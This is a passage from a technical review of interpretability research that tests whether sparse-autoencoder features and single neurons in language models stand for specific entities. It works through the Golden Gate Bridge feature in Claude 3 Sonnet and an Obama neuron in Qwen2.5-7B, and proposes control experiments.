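The 95% interval for the first increase runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so a natural value had little or no effect. The method doesn't seem to be the reason, because a separate direction for refusing instructions raised refusals by 29 points at a natural value.

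Che and Li also ran a test that would suit a Jordan feature well. They asked the same questions with a common name and a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game, and copied the known-entity feature's value from the first prompt into the second. If the feature explains why the model does better with the common name, copying it should recover the difference. The share recovered is

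$$\rho = \frac{\text{accuracy after copying} - \text{accuracy with the rare name}}{\text{accuracy with the common name} - \text{accuracy with the rare name}}$$

Over 500 pairs, using the common name instead of the less common one (for Jordan, these could be "Michael Jordan" and "His Airness") raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the entire residual stream at the name raised it by 10.6 points, so $\rho = 10.6/11.2 = 0.95$. Copying only the feature changed it by −0.2 points, so $\rho \approx -0.02$. The information the model needed was available at that token, but this feature carried essentially none of it.

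Installation copies a feature's value from a prompt that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't, and removal does the reverse. The two can give very different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li tested a direction that separates known from unknown entities. Installation transferred 0.89 of the natural difference in how often the model declined, while removal eliminated only 0.07. In Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding figures were 0.27 and 0.61. A researcher who only ablated the direction in Llama would conclude that it hardly matters, although its value is nearly enough to produce the behaviour. Both scores can be high, as they were for a set of 147 features for grammatical number in a small Pythia model, which scored about 0.95 on each.

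Accurate detection doesn't guarantee control over the output either. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found another SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that fired on 88% of invented entities and on no real ones. Amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 changed no refusals. The feature is in layer 22, after the attention heads in layers 18 and 20 that Ferrando and colleagues identified as retrieving facts, so it may come too late to affect them.

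### Moving Jordan's features to Batkin

A replication on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has no chat training, transferred Jordan's own features to Batkin, a step missing from the Haiku experiments. A base model doesn't decline to answer by default, so the experiment tests only whether the features carry information about the sport.

Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model put a probability of 72.8% on "basketball". For Batkin, its first choice was "golf" at 12.1%, and "basketball" had 3.4%. The experimenter found 4,697 transcoder features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin, and added them to the Batkin prompt at several multiples of their original values:

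| Multiple | Probability of "basketball" for Batkin | Most likely word |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 3.4% | golf |
| 1 | 8.7% | golf |
| 2 | 12.5% | basketball |
| 5 | 1.6% | course |
| 10 | 0.6% | course |

At twice their original strength, the features made basketball the most likely sport for a man the model knows nothing about. At five times the original strength, they mostly damaged the output. The effect was modest for thousands of features. The natural difference between the two prompts is $72.8 - 3.4 = 69.4$ points, and the features recovered 0.08 of it at their original strength and 0.13 at double strength.

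Ablating the same features on the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but ablating 4,697 random features lowered it by about 29 points on average, nearly as much. The drop is therefore no evidence that the features have anything in particular to do with Jordan.

The random control also has a problem, because it probably ablated most of the same features as the experiment. Ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so the random features probably came mostly from the 5,804 active on the Jordan prompt. Any two sets of 4,697 drawn from those share at least $2 \cdot 4{,}697 - 5{,}804 = 3{,}590$ features. Small sets that don't overlap would give a clearer answer. They would also be more informative about Jordan, because a set containing four fifths of the features active on a prompt will include features for his surname and for sport as well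 as any feature for the man.

The replication then moved to Arabic, where Jordan's features raised the tracked word from 18.7% to 28.0% at their original strength but lowered it to 5.2% at double strength. This might suggest that the Arabic features tolerate less amplification than the English ones, but the two experiments differ in more than language:

- **The control name.** The English prompts keep "Michael" and change only the surname. The Arabic prompts compare مايكل جوردان (Māykil Jūrdān) with محمد باتكين (Muḥammad Bātkīn), so the features found only on Jordan's prompt can include features for the name Michael.
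- **The tracked word.** The Arabic word is كرة (kura), which means "ball". It begins the names of both basketball, كرة السلة, and football, كرة القدم. A higher probability could mean that the model has moved towards football.

A fairer comparison would use مايكل باتكين (Māykil Bātkīn) as the control and measure the probability of the whole phrase for basketball.

### Features for a name the model is about to write

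The role of a name in a sentence can also affect which features fire. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied this in GPT-2 small with prompts like "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Munigety trained a 1,024-feature SAE on layer 9 at the last token of such prompts.

For each of 16 first names, at least one feature had an average value of 30 to 52 when that person was the indirect object, and 0 to 7 when the same person was the subject. The name appears in the prompt either way, so these features do more than detect the string. But they don't seem to be referent features either, because the same person is present in both kinds of sentence. They most likely prepare the model to write the name, since the next word is always the indirect object's name. A continuation that calls for the subject's name,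 such as "The person who gave the book was", would show whether a feature depends on the person's role or on the next word.

Munigety then ablated the features and measured the difference between the model's logits for the right and wrong names. Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. On ordinary prompts the difference was about 3.7, so the right name was roughly 40 times as probable as the wrong one. Ablating a name's feature reduced the difference by 0.67 on average when that name was the answer, which lowers the ratio to about 20. It had essentially no effect on prompts with other answers. The features therefore have a specific effect, but they are rarely necessary for the model to choose correctly.

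When Munigety ablated the 15 most selective features together, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. He attributes this to redundant pathways, which is plausible. But the ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so on a prompt about Mary the ablation probably removed only one or two features that mattered. Ablating several features for the same name would test redundancy better.

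He also reports that more selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten features, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. The least selective feature, for the name Dan, went against the trend, with the third-smallest effect. Still, the figures show that a highly selective feature can have a small effect.

The more important result came from rewording the prompt to "After Mary and Tom arrived at the shop, it was Tom who handed a book to". The average effect of ablating a feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, even though the features fired almost as strongly as before and the main attention head involved in choosing the name worked almost as well. A Jordan feature could likewise fire on every mention of him but affect the answer only in some sentences, so the ablation has to cover several wordings of each question.

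### Controls for an intervention

Suppose a model can no longer correctly state where Jordan was born after researchers ablate a Jordan feature. They need four controls before they can count this as evidence for a referent feature.

Random features show how much damage any change of the same size would do. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) compared chosen features with random directions in the open model Qwen3-1.7B, matching the overall distortion of the residual stream. Suppressing three chosen features together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. The random directions still made the model's vocabulary about a third less varied, so they are not harmless. For ablation, the random features must be active on the prompt and outside the set under test.

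One control is to ablate another person's feature. If ablating a feature for Scottie Pippen damages answers about Jordan as much as ablating Jordan's own feature does, the effect may be general to basketball players rather than specific to Jordan. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* includes a similar control, in which activating the neuron for the wrong entity almost never produced the right answer.

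None of the experiments above includes a namesake. The researcher can first check that the model can tell the statistician from the player, then ablate the player's feature while asking about the statistician.

Testing a feature at several strengths can reveal effects that a test at one strength would miss. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe a feature whose strongest examples suggest the label "AI self-disclaimer". With the feature unchanged, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained disclaimers. Turning the feature up far enough removed them completely, and at an intermediate strength the model sometimes wrote in a coherent, contemplative voice instead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that common automatic checks for repetition and length detected no failures in some texts whose vocabulary had shrunk to a third of its normal variety, so someone has to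 read the outputs.

At least one of the strengths should lie within the feature's natural range. For an SAE feature, that range includes zero, its value on most text, but not negative values, which the ReLU prevents. Changing more than one token is also worthwhile before concluding that a direction has no effect. Refusals fell by 5 points when Che and Li set their refusal direction to zero at one token in one layer, and by 45 points when they removed it at every token and layer.

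With these controls, the results for Jordan might look like this. The figures are invented, and each is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after setting the features to zero:

| Features ablated | Player's birthplace, with his name | Player's birthplace, from a description | Statistician's university | Rules of basketball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 40 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Pippen | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
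| Random, average of 20 sets | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

After subtracting the random baseline, ablating the Jordan feature causes a loss of 37 points when the question names the player and 27 when it only describes him. It barely affects answers about the statistician or the rules of basketball, and ablating Pippen's feature has little effect on answers about Jordan. If the first row had been 40, 3, 38 and 2, the same 40-point loss on the named question would have come from a name-token feature.

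## Two worked cases: a bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and an Obama neuron in Qwen2.5

Two published units have enough evidence to apply the tests one by one. The first is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which became famous in 2024 when Anthropic amplified it until the model described itself as the bridge. The second is a neuron for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B, the best documented of the 200 neurons in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*.

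### The bridge feature on English text

Templeton and colleagues found the bridge feature in their largest SAE, which has 34 million features. They presented it alongside three others whose meaning looked straightforward, so it is not a typical feature. The five examples of strong activation they print all contain the words "Golden Gate Bridge", so the feature could be responding to those words, to the bridge itself or to the topic.

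To measure specificity, they drew about 1,000 of the feature's firings from the SAE's training text. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, then scored how well each text fitted the label:

- 0 if the label is irrelevant to the whole text
- 1 if it is only vaguely related, or related to a distant part of the text
- 2 if it is loosely related to the words on which the feature fires, or related to the text near them
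- 3 if it cleanly identifies those words

The strongest firings all fitted the label well, and nearly all were references to the bridge. The feature also fired more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. But a text containing "Golden Gate Bridge" would score 3 whether the feature responds to the bridge or to its name, so the scale cannot distinguish the two.

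A list of competing features is more useful here. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", these five were the most active, in order:

1. the bridge feature
2. a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages
3. a feature for words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
4. a feature for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, again in several languages
5. a feature for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

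The third looks like a name-token feature and the fifth like a topic feature. The SAE already has a feature for the words "Golden Gate", so the bridge feature is less necessary for representing them. However, these labels also come from reading examples. Texts about Golden Gate Park would be a better check, because the third feature should fire strongly on them and the bridge feature should not.

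### Most firings are weak

Critics have objected that Claude 3 Opus rated the feature's median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. They argue that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes only the feature's strongest activations.

How serious this is depends on how one counts. Suppose that a feature fires 1,000 times, 100 times on references to the bridge with a value of 8, and 900 times on other text with a value of 0.5. (These figures are invented.) Its specificity is $100/1{,}000 = 0.10$. If each firing counts in proportion to its value, the share that belongs to the bridge is

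$$\frac{100 \cdot 8}{100 \cdot 8 + 900 \cdot 0.5} = \frac{800}{1{,}250} = 0.64$$

With a firing threshold of 4, specificity is 1. All three numbers describe the same feature.

Templeton and colleagues reply that very weak activations probably mean little. They report that rounding small activations to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse, and they argue that the largest activations affect the model most.

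Within a single feature, this last argument is reasonable, because doubling the value doubles the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream. But a weakly active feature can still be important. On two prompts where the researchers ablated every active feature, a feature's activation correlated only 0.12 with the effect of removing it. One of the prompts was about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. There, a California feature ranked 97th by activation but had one of the five largest effects on the answer.

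The bridge feature can also fire weakly because its direction overlaps with those of related features. The closest directions include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco. Suppose the bridge and Alcatraz directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3. If a text about Alcatraz has an activation of 10 along the Alcatraz direction, its component along the bridge direction is $10 \cdot 0.3 = 3$. If the encoder weights equal the bridge direction and the bias is $-2$, the bridge feature has a value of $3 - 2 = 1$, although the text never refers to the bridge.

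Templeton and colleagues list this kind of interference as one possible cause. The value may also reflect the model's confidence, the feature may really respond weakly to related things, or the SAE may separate features imperfectly. A researcher could test for interference by subtracting the Alcatraz feature's contribution and checking whether the bridge feature still fires.

For now, the label is well supported only when the feature fires strongly. Someone who uses the feature to detect mentions of the bridge should set a high threshold and then check how many mentions it misses.

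### Wikipedia in six languages

Templeton and colleagues did not measure sensitivity systematically, because it is hard to generate an unbiased set of texts about a concept. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, after removing any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every example they show.

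This rules out a feature for the English string, since none of the sentences contains it. The sentences still share a good deal besides the bridge:

| Language | Name of the bridge | Other clues |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 金門大橋, a translation | San Francisco, California, the Golden Gate strait |
| Japanese | ゴールデン・ゲート・ブリッジ, a transliteration, and 金門橋, a translation | San Francisco Bay, the Pacific |
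| Korean | 골든게이트 교, a partial transliteration, and 금문교, a translation | California, the strait |
| Russian | мост Золотые ворота, a translation | San Francisco, the strait |
| Vietnamese | Cầu Cổng Vàng and Kim Môn kiều, both translations | the strait |
| Greek | Γκόλντεν Γκέιτ, a transliteration | the strait, under a translated name |

The Russian name, *Zolotye vorota*, sounds nothing like "Golden Gate", so a feature for the sound of the English name would not respond to it. But every sentence translates the words "golden gate" at least once. The Greek sentence transliterates the name of the bridge but translates the name of the strait as χρυσή πύλη. Because the researchers averaged over the whole sentence, a feature for the phrase "golden gate" in any language could score highly on all six.

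The sentences also don't fully rule out the topic reading, because several name San Francisco or its bay and most describe a suspension bridge. The feature is less likely to represent San Francisco in general, because the SAE has many separate features for the city and its landmarks, and the bridge feature outranked them all. It could still represent bridges in San Francisco.

Three further groups of texts would help decide between these readings:

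- **The San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge.** It is partly a suspension bridge and is in the same city, so its Wikipedia openings share most of the clues but not the name.
- **Other golden gates.** Золотые ворота is also the Russian name of medieval city gates in Kyiv and Vladimir. A feature for the phrase should fire on them, and a feature for the bridge should not.
- **Another bridge with the same name.** In Taiwan, 金門大橋 is the name of the Kinmen Bridge, which opened in 2022. The characters are exactly those of the Chinese sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge.

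The Kinmen Bridge is the clearest namesake, but it is recent and Claude 3 Sonnet dates from March 2024, so the researcher would first have to check whether the model knows about the bridge.

Descriptions that don't name the bridge are also missing. "The orange suspension bridge between San Francisco and Marin County" could serve as one, with "the grey double-decked bridge between San Francisco and Oakland" as its control.

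### Photographs of the bridge

The bridge feature also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. The photographs are stronger evidence than the translations, because a photograph without lettering contains no form of the name.

The researchers found that some features fire strongly on almost any picture, so they excluded every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature was the most active on a picture of the bridge. Next came one feature for places and things in San Francisco and another for the city's phone numbers, followed by one for landmarks and nature trails.

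A picture of Taylor Swift is an easy control because any feature for bridges, landmarks or San Francisco would pass this comparison. Two San Francisco features came second and third. Much harder controls would be the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, a red suspension bridge that many visitors compare with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the Bay Bridge, which is also in San Francisco but looks different.

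The researchers also chose their example pictures by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons, so the examples don't show how often the feature fires on pictures of the bridge. As with the Halle Berry neuron, the photographs don't rule out that the feature responds to the recalled name. A photograph of the Kinmen Bridge would help test this.

### The model that thought it was a bridge

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at every token to ten times the highest value they had seen in the SAE's training data, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

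Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announced a public version of the model, which was online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) describes asking it to name a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which it justified partly by the bird's orange colour.

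Tolls, fog and the colour orange are facts about the bridge, so these answers do more than repeat its name. But a name-token feature could have produced them indirectly, because once the model has written "Golden Gate", or is about to, it can add the rest from its ordinary knowledge of the bridge. The pelican answer is consistent with this, since it gives the name before the colour.

A better test would require an answer that doesn't include the name. For example, the researcher could invent a "Price Bridge", turn the feature up on that name alone, and ask which city the bridge is in. A referent feature should make "San Francisco" more likely. A San Francisco feature would do the same, so the researcher should also ask what year the bridge opened, since the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 and the Bay Bridge in 1936.

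The steering strength is also a problem. The researchers typically needed values outside the natural range to get interesting results, while values around 100 times the maximum tended to produce nonsense. They suspect that a single feature needs a larger value because several related features normally fire with it. This is plausible and easy to test by setting the bridge, San Francisco and landmark features to their natural values together. Until someone does this, the result shows what an extreme value can cause but is weak evidence about the feature's normal role. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes these early experiments as qualitative.

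The study reports no ablation of the bridge feature, but its ablations on a prompt about Kobe Bryant are a good model for one. Setting the Bryant feature to zero was among the changes that most reduced the model's preference for the correct answer, Sacramento. When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, and the California and Los Angeles features had small ones. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. A similar test for the bridge could ask which strait it crosses, once naming the bridge and once describing it.

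### Finding the Obama neuron

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* starts from a list of entities instead of a feature. It calls a neuron that responds to one entity and helps the model recall facts about it an entity cell, after the grandmother cell of neuroscience. The paper takes 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. For each entity, it runs prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and picks the neuron with the highest stability score, which is the squared average of its $z$ values divided by their standard deviation.

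The top neuron for Obama is neuron 10941 in layer 2. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron is in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28 layers.

The paper lists 100 attributes for the prompts but reports only two prompts per entity. With only two values, a neuron can get a high stability score by chance. A neuron with values of 9 and 11 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, for a stability score of 100. A neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.01 responds much more weakly, but its stability score is about $9.03/0.005 \approx 1{,}800$. The model has over half a million neurons, so many could have two nearly equal values by chance.

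Chance alone would spread the top neurons evenly across layers, with about 21% in the first six. But the score favours early layers. The prompts about Obama differ only in the words before his name, and early layers have mixed little information from those words into the activation at "Obama". Early neurons therefore tend to vary less between prompts, which makes the score's denominator smaller and the score higher. The concentration in early layers is probably partly real and partly a product of the score. The score can't fully explain it, because the same procedure finds a wider spread and deeper neurons in four other model families.

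For some names in the results table, it is unclear what the neuron responds to. Georgia has a neuron in layer 1, but "The origin of Georgia" could refer to the country or the US state. The neurons for the films *Cars*, *Up*, *Flight* and *Seven* might just as well respond to the ordinary words. The country Jordan has neuron 1661 in layer 2, and an obvious check would be to test whether that neuron also responds to "Michael Jordan".

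### Suppressing the neuron

To test whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers multiplied each neuron's value by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. They scored the model's recall of facts on a scale where 1 is normal and the baseline is its answers about unknown names. At a factor of −3, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

Across the 200 entities, 131 neurons passed a check for this pattern, meaning that suppression clearly reduced recall of the entity without generally disrupting the model. The rate varied by category:

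| Category | Neurons that passed |
|---|---|
| People | 26 of 48 (54%) |
| Places | 56 of 82 (68%) |
| Organisations | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Other, mostly films and series | 45 of 64 (70%) |

People thus did worst among the larger groups. The neurons for Jordan the country, George W. Bush and Muhammad Ali all failed.

The paper describes a pass as evidence that the model needs the neuron. But a factor of −3 makes the neuron write three times its usual vector in the opposite direction, which can cancel what other neurons contribute about Obama. Recall could therefore fall even if the model doesn't need the neuron. A factor of zero would test necessity more directly.

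Trump is a useful control for general damage, but he differs from Obama in both name and identity. A neuron for the word "Obama" would give the same result, as would the neuron for the word "Cars" if the question asks who directed *Cars*.

### Putting Obama into an empty slot

The next experiment ran in the other direction. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activation at "X" to an average over entities. They then changed one neuron at "X" to

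$$m + \alpha\,(v - m)$$

where $m$ is the neuron's average value over entities, $v$ is its usual value for the target entity and $\alpha$ is the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, the neuron has the value that it would have for Obama.

They used the 131 neurons that had passed the suppression check, and counted only the 109 questions that the model already answered correctly with the name. An answer was correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens:

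| At the placeholder | Correct |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity and the wrong entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average entity and the right neuron | 63.3% |

The method succeeded for 41 of 79 entities with one neuron, and using several neurons raised this only to 42.

The difference is large, but the researchers chose the best strength for each entity from nine options between 1 and 200. They acknowledge that this could make the result look better than a fixed strength would. A fair control would also get the best of nine attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed $1 - 0.982^9 \approx 15\%$ of the time, so this selection would explain only a small part of the 63.3%. The more serious concern is that setting the neuron to a value 200 times as far from the average as usual may have effects that never occur in ordinary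 text.

As with the California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the neuron could also be supplying only the word "Obama", which later layers use to look up his wife.

### Spellings, an acronym and other scripts

The best evidence against a pure name-token reading comes from repeating the search with other forms of a name. The researchers tested each kind of change on one entity:

- **Spelling and phrasing.** Most variants of "Barack Obama" had the same top neuron as the original.
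- **Acronym.** "FBI" and its full form both led to neuron 11955 in layer 2.
- **Language and script.** Forms of "Paris" in several languages led to neuron 231 in layer 1.

Finding the same neuron by chance among half a million is very unlikely. The FBI result is the most informative, because the acronym and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" end in different tokens. The Obama result is weaker, since a misspelling can leave most of the name intact.

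The Paris result has the same weakness as the Wikipedia sentences about the bridge, because a neuron for the English word "Paris" in any script would give the same result. Russian could help distinguish the two explanations because it has different words for the city, Париж (*Parizh*), and the Trojan prince Paris, Парис (*Paris*). A neuron for the city should respond only to the first, while one for the English word should respond to both.

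With one entity for each kind of change, it is hard to know how general these results are, though the other models give some idea. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model with further training as an assistant, had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its neurons passed the suppression check. This shows that the neurons survive that training, but the two models share most of what they learned. The evidence was weaker in the newer Qwen3-8B, where the Obama and Trump comparison was noisy. The paper shows London and Paris for that model instead because they separated more cleanly.

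Four models from other families did worse still:

| Model | Passed suppression check, of 200 | Of those, passed placeholder test | Same top neuron for other forms of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

The last column combines spelling variants, acronyms and translations, with ten attempts per probe, so the differences between the models may be noise. Requiring an exact match is also strict, since a neuron that drops from first to second place counts as a failure. Even so, the clean result from Qwen2.5 doesn't hold in other model families.

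### Three neurons with two entries each

The paper's full table of 200 entities contains evidence on the question of names that its main text doesn't discuss. Three pairs of entries have the same top neuron:

| Entries | Shared neuron | Suppression check |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid and Atlético de Madrid | layer 2, 10473 | both passed |
| Troy and Helen of Troy | layer 2, 17460 | Troy passed, Helen failed |
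| Japan and the Empire of Japan | layer 1, 7726 | both passed |

Suppressing this neuron damages answers about both the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, so at least this neuron is not specific to one entity.

One explanation is that these are name-token neurons. The search reads every neuron at the last token of the name, and both names in each pair end in the same word. The other explanation is that the neurons respond to related things, as many neurons in the human brain do.

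The rest of the table counts against both explanations in their simplest form. Mexico and New Mexico end in the same word but have different top neurons. Many related entries with different last words also have different top neurons, including Japan and Tokyo, New York and New York City, and Jesus and Jesus in Islam. The last-word explanation still fits better, because the other three pairs with a shared last word do share a top neuron.

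Layer depth may explain the exception. The shared neurons are in layers 1 and 2, where the model may still be joining the words of a name. New Mexico's neuron is in layer 4, by which point the model may have combined "New" with "Mexico".

But a referent reading also fits all four pairs. "Atlético de Madrid" mentions the city, just as "Helen of Troy" mentions Troy and "Empire of Japan" mentions Japan, while "New Mexico" does not mention the country Mexico in the same way. The Madrid neuron could therefore be a referent neuron for the city that the search wrongly assigned to the club as well. Helen's failure on the suppression check fits this reading, although with two questions per entity it could easily be noise.

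A test can separate these explanations by varying the last word and the relation independently:

| Text | Last word "Madrid" | The city itself | Things related to the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| The football club Atlético de Madrid | fires | fires | fires |
| The Mexican president Miguel de la Madrid | fires | no | no |
| The capital of Spain | no | fires | fires |
| The Madrid-based club, in a text that calls it only Rayo Vallecano | no | no | fires |

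The researcher should compare the neuron's value on these texts, because a neuron can respond strongly to a name without being the top-ranked neuron for it. Suppressing the neuron would be a second check. If the neuron responds to the word, suppressing it should also make the model worse at naming the country that Miguel de la Madrid governed.

The same design works for Obama. Michelle Obama shares his surname and is closely associated with him, Joe Biden is associated with him but has a different name, and the Japanese city of Obama shares only the word. The paper reports no test on namesakes for Obama or any other entity. The FBI result makes it unlikely that the FBI neuron responds only to name tokens, but the Obama neuron could plausibly be responding to the surname rather than the man.

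### The results side by side

In the table below, "not run" means that the study reports no such test.

| Test | Golden Gate Bridge feature | Entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer present when the unit fires | Partial: holds for strong firings only | Not run |
| Same name, different bearer | Not run | Not run |
| Misspellings and rephrased names | Not run | Passed for most forms of "Barack Obama" |
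| Acronym | Not run | Passed for the FBI |
| Descriptions without the name | Not run | Not run |
| Related things | Partial: fires weakly on other landmarks | Partial: Obama's neuron spares Trump, but three related pairs share neurons |
| Other languages and scripts | Partial: top feature on all six sentences, but each contains "golden gate" in translation | Partial: passed for Paris, with no namesake |
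| Pictures | Partial: fires on the bridge, with few hard controls | Not run: the model takes only text |
| Turning the unit up | Partial: clear effect at ten times the maximum | Partial: 63.3% correct, with the best of nine strengths |
| Suppressing the unit | Not run | Partial: 131 of 200 passed, with the sign reversed |
| Wrong unit as a control | Not run | Passed: 1.8% correct |
| Same result in other model families | Not run | Failed: few neurons passed the checks, and 30% to 50% of name forms matched |
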